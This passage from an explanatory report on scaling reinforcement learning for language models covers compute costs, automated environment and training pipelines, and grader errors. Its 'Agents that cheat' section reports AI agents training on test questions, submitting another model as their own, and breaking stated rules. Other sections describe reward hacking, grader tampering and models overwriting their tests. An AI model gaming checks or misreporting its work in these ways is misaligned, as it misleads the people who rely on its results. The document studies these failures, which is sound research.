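5. RL looked cheap only because it started from almost nothing. If RL costs 1 percent as much as pretraining, ten times as much RL raises the total training bill by about 9 percent. If RL already costs as much as pretraining, ten times as much RL multiplies the bill by 5.5.

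Ord also argued that much of RL's benefit comes from teaching models to use longer chains of thought well, about 30 times longer in one example. Those extra tokens add to the cost of every answer. Ord concluded that one more tenfold increase in RL might bring another jump in reasoning, but that further growth would no longer be cheap.

The first two steps are the best supported, though the evidence comes from one company's models and one kind of mathematics test. The millionfold figure is much less certain because it comes from multiplying several rough conversion rates, and a modest error in any of them changes the result greatly. For example, if 100 times as much pretraining were equivalent to 300 times as much inference instead of 1,000, the figure would fall from a million to about 90,000.

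Longer attempts may partly explain why gains grow so slowly with computing power. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total computing grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the computing allows only 10 times as many steps.

### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve on a task the model can already do. It objects that the evidence on RL is thin because Ord read the slopes from a few points on graphs with no numbers on the computing axis. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a later version of the essay, partly answers this by including a labelled copy of the graphs, which confirms that each covers a hundredfold range of computing power.

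Better algorithms could also improve the rate. Epoch AI points out that ScaleRL's scores rose more than twice as steeply as those of ordinary GRPO in Khatri and colleagues' comparison. Those runs were far smaller than o1's or o3's, so the same advantage may not hold at OpenAI's scale. But they show that the rate depends on the algorithm, so other RL runs may improve at a different rate from OpenAI's early models.

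Anything that makes generating text cheaper also makes RL cheaper, because much of the computing power goes to generating attempts. In a typical run by Khatri and colleagues, 64 of the 80 chips did only that. On Ord's figures, a tenfold increase in RL adds about 15 points on AIME. If attempts became ten times cheaper, a developer could gain those 15 points without spending more, but gaining another 15 would still require a further tenfold increase in RL.

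Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls about five- to tenfold each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same result and cost about a third as much, even with its higher price per token. Distillation is one reason for such savings, because a developer can pay for one large RL run and pass the results on to smaller models. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models tend to be more brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks, so the real savings may be smaller.

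Epoch AI also argues that RL lets models do some tasks that the earlier model could not have done with any amount of inference. Ord's exchange rate between RL and inference does not apply to such tasks. These replies weaken the claim that RL is close to its limit, but they do not change the basic pattern of diminishing returns.

### Where the computing goes

Developers have kept increasing RL anyway. Lambert compares the two stages of training for three models:

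| Model | Pretraining, million GPU-hours | RL, million GPU-hours | RL relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 | 0.14 | about 5% |
| Beam, from Reflection AI (October 2026) | under 4.1 | about 7.1 | over 170% |
| Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines (November 2026) | about 0.11 | about 0.44 | about 400% |

The pretraining figure for Inkling 2 Small is Lambert's estimate, because the company published how long pretraining took but not how many chips it used. DeepSeek used older chips than Reflection AI did, so the increase in RL computing from R1 to Beam is larger than the fiftyfold increase in hours.

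For a model like Beam, ten times as much RL would multiply the total cost of training by nearly seven, so RL is no longer the small added expense that Ord described.

However, GPU-hours exaggerate RL's share of the arithmetic. In pretraining, a chip can process thousands of tokens at once because the text already exists. In RL, the chip must read the model's weights from memory for each new token of an attempt, which leaves its arithmetic units idle. Generating many attempts at once reduces this idle time, but some chips may still be idle until the longest attempts finish. As a hypothetical example, if a chip did only a quarter as much arithmetic per hour in RL as in pretraining, and pretraining took close to the full 4.1 million hours, Beam's RL would have involved less than half as much arithmetic as its pretraining. GPU-hours are still the better guide to cost, since a developer pays for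 a chip even when it is idle.

Spending on this scale shows that developers expect RL to be worth the investment, but not that they are right, because companies copy one another and can misjudge investments. The totals also can't confirm or refute Ord's rate, because developers now spread RL over many kinds of task, and fifty times as many hours does not mean fifty times as much practice at mathematics.

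Progress from a single base model would be better evidence. According to industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of gains came from more RL and other training after pretraining, rather than from more pretraining. But OpenAI could have improved its tasks, graders and SFT data meanwhile, and any of these could have raised scores without more computing power.

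## How much of the work runs without people

RL's update rule needs no human help, but people still have to choose the task, decide what counts as success, build the environments, write the graders, pick the training settings, and work out what went wrong when scores stall. Figures for computing power don't include this labour.

During 2026, researchers automated parts of most of these steps, and some handed the entire job to AI agents.

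### What environments cost

Environments are probably the largest human expense. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports that major AI companies have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on them, and that startups supplying them have raised hundreds of millions of dollars. These reports cover plans and investments, so they don't show what anyone paid for an environment. As a rough guide, $1 billion divided among a million environments, the number Lambert gives for a large run, is $1,000 each. The real cost must vary enormously, because a short program can produce any number of arithmetic puzzles, while BenchFlow needed physicists to write its research tasks.

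Developers can get more out of human work by building environments that adjust to the model. Liu and colleagues describe RLVE, a 2025 project whose developers built 400 environments by hand. Each environment adapts its difficulty during training. Such environments stay useful longer than a fixed set of questions, but a collection of them still grows only as fast as people can write new ones.

### A pipeline that writes environments

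Apple researchers automated most of this writing for tasks in which an agent operates software tools. Their pipeline, SynthAPI, appears in Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*. It works as follows:

1. People define eight categories of app, such as shopping, finance and messaging. A language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, invents an app in one of them and lists what a user can do there, such as returning an order.
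2. The model writes the structure of the app's database, then the functions that read or change it. These functions are the tools that the agent will use.
3. The pipeline samples a few of the app's features, and the model writes a task that uses them. A simple task might be to buy a red mug.
4. The model writes a verifier, which compares the database before and after an attempt and returns pass or fail.
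5. The model fills the database with what the task requires, here a red mug and a customer account, and adds unrelated records as distractions.
6. The model writes a reference solution, a program that completes the task with the same tools.
7. The pipeline tests the verifier twice and discards the task if either test goes wrong.

If v is the verifier, D₀ the starting database and s the reference solution, a task survives only if

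v(D₀) = 0 and v(s(D₀)) = 1

The verifier must therefore fail the untouched database, which removes verifiers that pass everything. It must also pass the database left by the reference solution, which removes impossible tasks and verifiers that reject correct work.

A bad verifier can still meet both conditions. Suppose it checks only that the customer has placed a new order. It will fail the untouched database and pass the reference solution, but it will also pass an agent that buys a blue mug. Because one model writes the task, the verifier and the solution, it may make the same mistake in all three. The reference solution can also look up anything in the database directly, while an agent has to find the same information through the tools, which may be impossible for some tasks.

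Szot and colleagues generated 458,752 tasks in 64 apps with 10,472 tools in total. They trained 849 models on different selections of the tasks to learn what makes a good collection. As the collections grew, adding new apps and new starting databases became more valuable than adding tasks in the same apps. A formula that included the mix of apps, databases and tasks predicted the scores of the largest training runs with an average error of about 0.03 on their combined scale, compared with 0.17 for a formula based only on the number of tasks.

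However, this study trained its models by SFT. The verifiers could also be used for RL, but the researchers judged hundreds of RL runs too expensive. Instead, they had a stronger model, GLM-5.2, make up to four attempts at each task, kept the first one that passed, and trained the smaller models to imitate it. This is a much easier test for a verifier than RL would be, because GLM-5.2 was only attempting the tasks, whereas a model in RL is rewarded for anything the verifier passes, including a blue mug. The results show that automatically written environments can produce good examples, but not that their verifiers would be reliable in RL.

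The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods for checking whether environments are correct are well established, but methods for judging whether they are varied, complex and realistic enough are not. For example, a program can confirm that a simulated shop's code runs, but it can't easily confirm that the shop resembles a real one.

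### Models that set their own tasks

A model that keeps improving on a fixed set of tasks eventually finds most of them too easy to learn from. Self-play is meant to avoid this by having the model write new tasks as it improves. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system, one model both proposes and solves tasks. It starts from very few examples and earns a reward for proposing tasks near the limit of its ability. Liu and colleagues point out that such a model can't propose tasks beyond its own knowledge and tends to amplify its own errors.

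Their system, SPADE, gives the task-writing role more material and a larger job. One model alternates between designing environments and acting in them. As designer, it reads documents sampled from a large collection of pretraining text, consults a memory of earlier environments, and writes a complete program with its own rules and rewards. It also writes a hint, such as a sketch of part of the solution. After the system has thrown out programs that don't run, the model attempts each environment with and without the hint. The designer's reward is

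average score with the hint − average score without it

If the model scores 0.7 with the hint and 0.2 without it, the designer's reward is 0.5. The reward is zero for an impossible environment, because the model fails with or without the hint, and for one that the model already solves every time. This rewards the designer for writing environments that the model can almost solve. Both roles share the same weights, so GRPO trains the designer and solver together.

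The designer could exploit the formula by building an environment that asks for a secret number and reveals it only in the hint. This would earn the designer the full reward without teaching the solver anything. Liu and colleagues include measures against reward hacking in their recipe, so someone had to anticipate such cases.

Across eight tests in mathematics, science, programming and reasoning, SPADE with a 30-billion-weight model scored on average 5.3 points higher than the best method that used a fixed set of environments. RLVE was one of the methods it beat. In a separate experiment on using tools, a model of the same size gained 13.9 points on one test and 5.7 on another. This is good evidence that a model can replace some hand-built environments during RL. It is weaker evidence for the paper's larger goal of open-ended self-improvement, because the paper's examples come from a run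 of only about 400 steps. People also chose the subject areas, the collection of documents and the rules for accepting an environment.

### Choosing the settings

Choosing training settings is easier to automate because a computer can try many of them and compare the scores. In *LLMZero* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a language model manages GRPO runs at Amazon. It studies the numbers and graphs from a run, changes several settings at once, and resumes training from any saved version. Every 15 minutes, a second agent compares the current run with the best so far and stops the current run if it looks unlikely to do better. It stopped 62 percent of the runs early.

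The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks. The table gives the scores on two of them, which cover questions about biomedical papers (PaperSearchQA) and general science (WildSci):

| Method | PaperSearchQA | WildSci |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.6% | 53.6% |
| Engineers' standard settings | 39.0% | 53.2% |
| Eight random combinations of settings | 37.6% | 55.8% |
| Eight combinations from a grid | 39.0% | 53.0% |
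| General-purpose coding agent | 40.2% | 56.6% |
| LLMZero | 42.6% | 58.5% |

On WildSci, settings that engineers had tuned on other tasks produced no gain, so a working grader and a standard recipe were not enough. LLMZero did best on all four tasks, but by modest margins. Each test had 500 questions, and LLMZero's lead over the standard settings on PaperSearchQA was 18 questions, a gap that chance alone could produce. The search used about 4,200 to 10,000 GPU-hours per task, so it saves engineers' time but requires a lot of computing.

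Tuning did not help where the model had no successes to learn from. Nine kinds of chemistry problem stayed at 0 percent with every method. Fang and colleagues attribute this to a skill the model lacks, such as writing valid chemical formulas in the required notation. Their experiment held the data and reward functions fixed, so it tested only the choice of settings.

### Watching a run and repairing it

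LLMZero works by comparing many runs. An engineer in charge of one long run has a different job, which includes noticing a crash at night, reading strange outputs and repairing a faulty grader. Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRL*, a project led by the Chinese company Meituan, divided this job among eight AI agents:

- Four monitors follow the training statistics, the model's attempts, its test scores and the state of the machines.
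- Three researchers separately diagnose any problem and propose a change. They criticise one another's proposals, test them cheaply where possible, and vote. For example, they can run a new reward rule on old attempts that the previous rule misjudged.
- One manager decides whether to apply the winning proposal. It can change some settings while the run continues. For changes to the code or data, it stops the run and resumes from a saved version.

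The agents supervised one 14.7-day run on software engineering tasks and recovered from 11 failures. The model's pass@1 rose from 52.3 to 65.1 percent. In another experiment, with Qwen3-4B, the system beat both a fixed recipe and a general-purpose agent on all nine tests. Neither experiment shows how well a skilled engineer would have managed the same training, but two weeks of unattended training would save a team a lot of tedious work.

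The agents' own ideas were less ambitious. In one Qwen3-4B run they made 131 initial proposals and applied 20 plans, all of which adjusted the existing recipe. The system applied none of the three proposals that would have redesigned the learning rule. Tang and colleagues conclude that current agents struggle to produce fundamental advances in method. The system's design may be partly responsible, since it required the agents to weigh risk, reversibility and the downside of interrupting training when they ranked proposals, which tends to favor small changes.

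### Giving an agent the entire job

The systems above automate one part of the work at a time, while *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can do all of it. The agent gets a small base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, but no training data or starter code. It may use any method, as long as it doesn't train on the test questions or submit a different model. The benchmark has 28 combinations of four base models and seven tests.

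In one of the published logs, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the programming score of Google's Gemma-3-4B, which failed all 20 problems in a first check. Claude found a public dataset, wrote a training script and filtered out examples that resembled the test. Its first training run would have taken about 15 hours and timed out with four hours left. Claude then cut the data from about 203,000 examples to 20,000, fixed a missing file and reached 28.7 percent. A final run with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3 percent. The agent's API fees were $4.62, and ten hours on the chip cost at most about $30.

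In the March 2026 results, the untrained models averaged 7.5 percent, with harder tests weighted more heavily. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 23.2 percent. The developers' own fine-tuned versions of the same models scored 51.1 percent.

Much of the agents' gain came from fixing the models' answer format. The untrained models scored 18.1 percent when their prompts contained a few worked examples, and the best agent improved on that by only about 5 points. Results also varied from run to run. GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5 percent on BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly, with a standard deviation of 41 points.

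On this kind of narrow skill, agents sometimes train a model to a higher score than its developers did. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma to score 89 percent on BFCL, while Google's own version scored 67 percent. The comparison favours the agent because it could sacrifice every other skill, while Google was building a general assistant. It is still the right comparison for someone who wants only the narrow skill.

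Scores rose quickly over the year. In the ICML version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent scored 27.9 percent. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists 33.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 on the benchmark's revised version 1.1, and reports 36.4 percent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from the team's own tests. Those tests used a weaker chip but gave the agents written procedures and useful datasets downloaded in advance, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

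*TrainExplorer* (2026) gives a breakdown for one base model, SmolLM3-3B:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol as trainer | Claude Opus 4.8 as trainer | Developer's own version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling functions) | 93.5% | 47.0% | 84.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.0% | 51.5% | 82.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 56.1% | 29.0% | 70.1% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 30.5% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 27.5% | 32.6% | 29.6% |
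| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 15.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.6% | 37.2% | 49.2% |
| Weighted average | 36.5% | 30.8% | 44.8% |

The untrained SmolLM3-3B averaged 4.5 percent, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed almost four-fifths of the gap with the developer's version. In March, the best agent had closed little more than a third of the gap across all four base models. By late 2026, an agent working alone for ten hours could do much of what a professional team had done for a small model, at least as these tests measure it.

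### The methods agents chose

These results are weak evidence about RL, because the agents rarely used it. Rank and colleagues found that every agent relied mainly on SFT. Only the Claude agents tried RL, always with GRPO after a round of SFT. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 33 percent of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3 percent. RL was rare partly because the benchmark allows only ten hours on one chip, which leaves little time for a model to generate thousands of attempts.

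Some of the later agents used distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a larger one. In Gao and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had the highest score, used it in 10 of its 28 runs, GLM-5.2 in two, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in none. Published logs show that Claude Fable 5 also used it, but only for health advice and creative writing, where no simple rule can check an answer. The benchmark allows distillation, although part of the improvement then comes from the larger model.

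The agents' experiments were also inefficient. GPT-5.5 completed 522 training rounds, of which only 108 improved on its earlier results, compared with 98 of 202 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The agents often made the mistake of leaving the setting for the end-of-text marker unchanged, which produced models that didn't stop writing when they should have. After Gao and colleagues wrote extra instructions about such mistakes, the number of sessions with too little training data fell from 22 to 3 in samples of 100, and the number with models that failed to stop fell from 23 to 14.

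They then showed that a model can learn to train models. An automatic pipeline searched research papers and an evaluation platform for usable datasets and turned them into 281 practice tasks. The researchers collected sessions in which strong agents worked on these tasks, kept 324 good ones, and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 35 billion weights on them, again using SFT. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0 percent, and it improved the base model in 26 of the 28 combinations, up from 11. The strong agents seldom improved a model on very hard mathematics, so few of those sessions were kept, and the fine-tuned agent did poorly on AIME as a result.

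### Agents that cheat

Even when an agent works unsupervised, someone has to check how it got its score. Rank and colleagues had a language model inspect the agents' code and data, and in one group of agents it flagged 23 cases of training on test material or something close to it. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs, or one run in seven. Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

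Some cases were blatant. MiniMax M2.5 loaded the full set of GPQA questions and repeated it ten times, with a code comment about wanting "to overfit to GPQA". Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model as its own work after several failed attempts at training. In one case that was harder to catch, Opus 4.6 copied test problems and added a suffix to the function names. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that the rules forbade using OpenAI's API to generate training data, but used it for that purpose hours later, probably because the rule had dropped out of its working memory.

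The benchmark gives a flagged run the base model's score, so detected cheating doesn't raise the averages. But the inspecting model can miss cases or raise false alarms. A company that let an agent train a model without this inspection could easily mistake memorised test answers for a new skill.

### Agents that build RL pipelines

*Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether agents can do RL engineering. Its six tasks range from training with a fixed rule-based reward to full online RL, in which the agent must build a system that collects new attempts from the model as it learns.

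The best result came on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. An AI agent first gave the model some supervised fine-tuning, then trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on games the model played itself. The model's score rose from 6.0 to 93.3. On DeepSearchQA, which requires long searches for information, the gain of 2.75 points was within the noise.

Swapping the language model behind the agent, with the rest of its software unchanged, moved the gain on interactive tasks from almost nothing to 78 points. ALFWorld was the only one of the six tasks where online RL produced an agent's best final result. On the other five, supervised methods did better within the same budget. Agents could therefore build a working RL pipeline in April 2026, but not reliably.

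### What people still did at the end of 2026

People chose the goal in all of these systems. PostTrainBench gives the agent a finished test. Researchers set the objective and budget for AutoRL's agents and decide whether the agents may use new sources of data. Setting the goal takes little work when a good test already exists, but it may be most of the work for a task such as medical coding, where experts have to agree on the right answers before anyone can write a grader.

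People were also still better at changing strategy. *RSI-Prime* (2026) cites a study in which agents could repair their code and repeat training many times, but rarely revised their original strategy when results were poor. The PostTrainBench agents behaved similarly. Some wrote as many as ten versions of a training script, nearly all of them for SFT.

Other jobs needed much less human attention than they had a year earlier. Agents could choose settings, restart failed runs and write practice environments for ordinary software tools. Given a small model and an existing test, an agent could also usually produce a better model on its own, although most of the improvement came from SFT and distillation. The big budgets for environments suggest that developers did not expect automation to be enough for harder kinds of work. A model can create a simulated shop and check whether someone has bought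 a mug, but BenchFlow still asked physicists to write problems worth training on.

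## Imperfect graders and tasks without a checkable answer

RL raises whatever the grader measures, so it improves a skill only to the extent that the grader's scores depend on that skill. A grader can reject correct work, for example when the answer key has "0.5" and the model writes "1/2". It can accept wrong work, for example when the unit tests don't include the input that makes a program fail. It can also be open to reward hacking, where the model learns to trigger false acceptances or change the grader itself. These faults affect training very differently, so a grader's overall error rate is a poor guide to its quality.

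### How often graders are wrong

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grader errors. In mathematics, programs that compare a final answer with a key rarely accept wrong answers, but on average they reject 7 to 14 percent of correct ones. On general science questions, they reject 42 to 65 percent of correct answers. Small settings also have a large effect, with four configurations of widely used mathematics graders accepting between 54 and 95 percent of the same answers, all of them equivalent to the key.

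Unit tests more often err by accepting wrong solutions. For 28.5 percent of the tasks sampled in one audit of SWE-bench Verified, repeated attempts produced a wrong repair that passed the tests. But when a language model wrote the tests, 61.9 percent of them were faulty and rejected even the reference repair. A trial run with a reference solution, as in SynthAPI, would catch such tests.

Even a proof checker verifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. If that statement mistranslates the original problem, the model can earn the reward by proving something trivial. Language models used as graders, often called judges, wrongly accept some answers and wrongly reject others, but they usually lean towards accepting. On MATH-500, one judge accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones.

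### When most rewarded attempts are wrong

False acceptances do the most damage when correct work is rare. Suppose 2 percent of a model's attempts are correct, and the grader accepts all of them plus 5 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 are correct and 980 are wrong, so the grader rewards the 20 correct attempts and 49 wrong ones. About 71 percent of the rewarded attempts are wrong, although the grader judged 95 percent of all attempts correctly.

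| Correct attempts | Share of rewarded attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 2% | 71% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

Whether this ruins the training depends on which wrong attempts the grader rewards. If the errors are random, each wrong attempt has a 5 percent chance of being rewarded, and every correct attempt is rewarded. In a large GRPO group, the average advantage is then +3.7 for a correct attempt and −0.07 for a wrong one. With a perfect grader, these would be +7.0 and −0.14. Training still pushes the model towards correct work, but about half as strongly.

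The outcome is worse if the 49 accepted attempts share a feature that always leads the grader to accept a wrong answer. Each then gets the same reward as a correct attempt, so even ideal training would leave the ratio of 49 to 20 unchanged. The model would end up with a perfect training score but be right only 29 percent of the time. Accuracy could be even lower if the feature carries over to new problems more easily than correct reasoning does.

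### How much random error training can tolerate

Gupta and Joshi combine the two error rates in one number:

J = 1 − (share of wrong attempts accepted) − (share of correct attempts rejected)

J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that grades at random. In theory, if the errors are random, the model learns more slowly as J falls, learns nothing when J is 0, and gets worse when J is negative. The grader in the example above has a J of 0.95.

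In some experiments, models learned despite a lot of random error in the rewards. Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the training questions, which makes J only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent with correct rewards. Qwen models can improve even when the reward carries no information, but this gain probably came from the remaining correct signal, because the model learned nothing when half the rewards were reversed.

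Other models are less robust. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30 percent of the rewards were reversed. El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model, though part of that drop may come from their training setup. In a programming experiment by Rad and colleagues (2026), a J of 0.3 lowered the final score from 20.8 to 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and to 14.6 when most were false acceptances. The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

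False rejections make training modestly less effective. When researchers had a small model recheck the answers that a mathematics program had rejected, the trained model's average score rose from 51.8 to 54.5 percent. Models can also learn to avoid being rejected. In one experiment, a model started answering in Chinese because the grader rejected answers in English.

### Errors a model can learn to trigger

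Egashira and colleagues (2026) built faults into an otherwise accurate arithmetic grader. With the accurate grader, the model reached 85.6 percent accuracy. When the grader also accepted any answer containing a particular word, accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, because using the word was easier than doing the arithmetic. When the grader accepted a different phrase instead, accuracy stopped rising at 64.3 percent. A phrase that worked only half the time had no such effect.

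Judges have faults like these even when nobody plants them. In one run, 94 percent of a model's responses became the same empty heading, which the judge approved. In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into blank answers. Retraining the judge on the known tricks prevented collapses, but a new search found other tricks that worked. Giving the model access to the grading program is riskier still. Wu and Tang (2026) describe a model that tampered with its grader in 99.9 percent of attempts and solved only 1.2 percent of the programming problems.

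Such failures are common enough to worry about, but not inevitable. Khalifa and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the chance to overwrite their tests, and only two learned to do so through RL alone. In a study of a programming benchmark, weak tests inflated the training score by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2. The effect did not grow over 800 steps.

A grader that is usable in a short training run can become a bad one in a longer run. In *G3PO*, Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with a reward that added a score for the final answer to a second model's score for the reasoning. When they tripled the length of training, the average reasoning score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 and the responses more than doubled in length, but final-answer accuracy fell from 76.4 to 74.8 percent. The drop is small and comes from a single run, but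 the large rise in the reasoning score brought no gain in accuracy.

The team's own method limited the damage by ranking every correct attempt above every wrong one and using the second model's score only to break ties. Under the same extended training, accuracy fell by 0.5 points. The reasoning score still rose to 0.77, so the method limited the exploitation but did not stop it.

### Rubrics as rewards

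Most work has no answer key or unit test. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues replaced the key with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

R = Σ wᵢ sᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion *i*, and sᵢ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. A rubric can also include criteria with negative weights for things the response should avoid.

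*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this method on Qwen3-4B, with a separate training run for each field. The score on a writing benchmark rose from 49.2 to 64.6 percent, and the score on research questions rose from 51.8 to 62.9. A separate language model, not the judge that gave the rewards, scored the tests. On two tests with fixed answers, the science score rose from 41.1 to 44.7 percent, but the score on medical exam questions fell from 65.2 to 62.6.

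The paper's main finding is about medical advice. Practising clinicians had written a second set of criteria, which the researchers kept out of training. These asked whether the response got the important decision right, such as telling the user clearly to seek emergency care. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had played no part in training, scored the responses on both sets:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Rubric score | Clinicians' criteria |
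|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| RL, criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with much shorter responses | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| RL, criteria grouped so that all in a group must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| RL, judge gives one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The rubric score rose by 5.5 points, while the score on the clinicians' criteria fell by 28.1 points. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for the case. Two judges who compared pairs of answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers, one in 66 percent of cases and the other in 94 percent.

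The cause seems to be that the reward adds up the points for each criterion. If a reminder to drink water earns as much as the correct decision about urgent care, a model can make up for a missed decision with a few easy reminders. The researchers confirmed this before any training. Mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised a response's reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss. SFT on example responses scored 66.3 on the clinicians' criteria, higher than any of the RL methods.

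A weak judge adds a separate problem because it may give credit that stronger judges would reject. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 25 steps, they had three stronger models recheck the same responses on the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. All three rejected 39 percent of these new credits at first and 65 percent by the end. The model's score on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training score was still rising.

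With a better judge, the share of rejected credits stayed between 15 and 21 percent, and the HealthBench score rose until the end of training. But Gupta and Joshi report that judges comparing responses without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 78 percent of prompts. A better judge applies the rubric more accurately but can't correct for what the rubric leaves out.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes catching these failures during training by regularly scoring the model with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different family, and watching for one score to rise while the other falls. A judge that is always a little too generous would shift its own scores but wouldn't cause this divergence. The method can still give a false alarm. If the second judge penalizes long answers, its score will fall as the answers grow, even if their content improves.

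Gains can be small when measured by something other than the training reward. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) notes that a model's score on its own training rubric is bound to rise, so the rise is weak evidence of improvement. The paper therefore uses two other judges to score a system that looks up documents and writes an answer. Adding a rubric to the reward raised a typical score from 0.743 to 0.755.

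### Checklists and self-grading

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tested a similar reward on a task whose results they could check exactly. Their prompts contained explicit requirements, such as three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel". One language model turned each prompt into a checklist, and a second answered yes or no to whether the response satisfied each item. The reward was the share of yes answers, so a response with two yes answers out of three earned 2/3.

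The researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark that uses fixed rules to check whether responses follow instructions. Its score rose from 73.9 to 85.0 percent when a judge supplied the reward, and to 88.9 percent when the benchmark's rules did. Since no language model scored the test, this is strong evidence that training with an imperfect judge can improve a real skill. One judge accepted 28 percent of the unmet requirements and rejected 13 percent of the met ones, for a J of 0.59, but training with it still raised the score to 84.2 percent.

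The quality of the checklist mattered as much as the judge. With that same judge, the model in training scored 82.4 percent after 200 steps using a strong model's checklists, but only 75.1 percent using checklists it wrote itself.

Dash and colleagues also had the model grade itself during training. This removes the need for a separate judge, but the model can then raise its reward by grading more leniently instead of writing better responses. Without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent in 400 steps while its training reward rose. The researchers then added examples with known correct judgments, took several votes on each item, and penalised yes votes on responses that had failed. With these safeguards, the score reached 77.0 percent after 100 steps. Self-grading gained 3 points, compared with 11 for the outside judge, and still needed labelled examples.

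### Using a reference answer without an exact match

Many questions have a reference answer that people can phrase in different ways. If the reference answer to "Is quantum physics deterministic?" is "No", an exact-match grader rejects "Quantum physics is not deterministic." Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, use the model's own probabilities to give such answers credit. The model writes several solutions to the same question, s₁, s₂ and so on. For an answer *a* and the reference answer *a**, the reward is

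R(a) = Σⱼ P(a | sⱼ) · P(a* | sⱼ) / Σⱼ P(a | sⱼ)

The reward for *a* is high if the solutions that tend to end in *a* also tend to end in the reference answer. For example, suppose there are two solutions. After the first, the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to *a* and 0.6 to the reference answer. After the second, it assigns 0.1 to each. The reward is (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.3 + 0.1), or about 0.48. Wrong answers can also receive a reward. On one problem whose answer was 14, the reward was 0.31 for 13 and almost zero for 94.

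Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 50,000 university-level questions from outside mathematics. They measured success with rules and multiple-choice keys, so the results don't depend on the model's own probabilities. The model's average score on six tests rose from 38.9 to 52.3 percent. With exact matching as the grader in training, it reached 49.5 percent, and with a separate model as the grader, 51.8. Exact matching was therefore enough for about four-fifths of the gain. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the score rose from 51.9 to 69.7 percent, but training on mathematics problems alone raised it to 64.8. The method works on questions from many fields if someone has already written the correct answers.

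### Chat and creative writing

Everyday conversation usually has no reference answer. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) went back to a reward model trained on human preferences, but had the model in training write out its reasoning before each response. They used about 7,500 real user prompts. After SFT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 19.4 on three chat benchmarks, and RL raised this to 44.0. A version trained without the written reasoning rose from 18.5 to 35.8.

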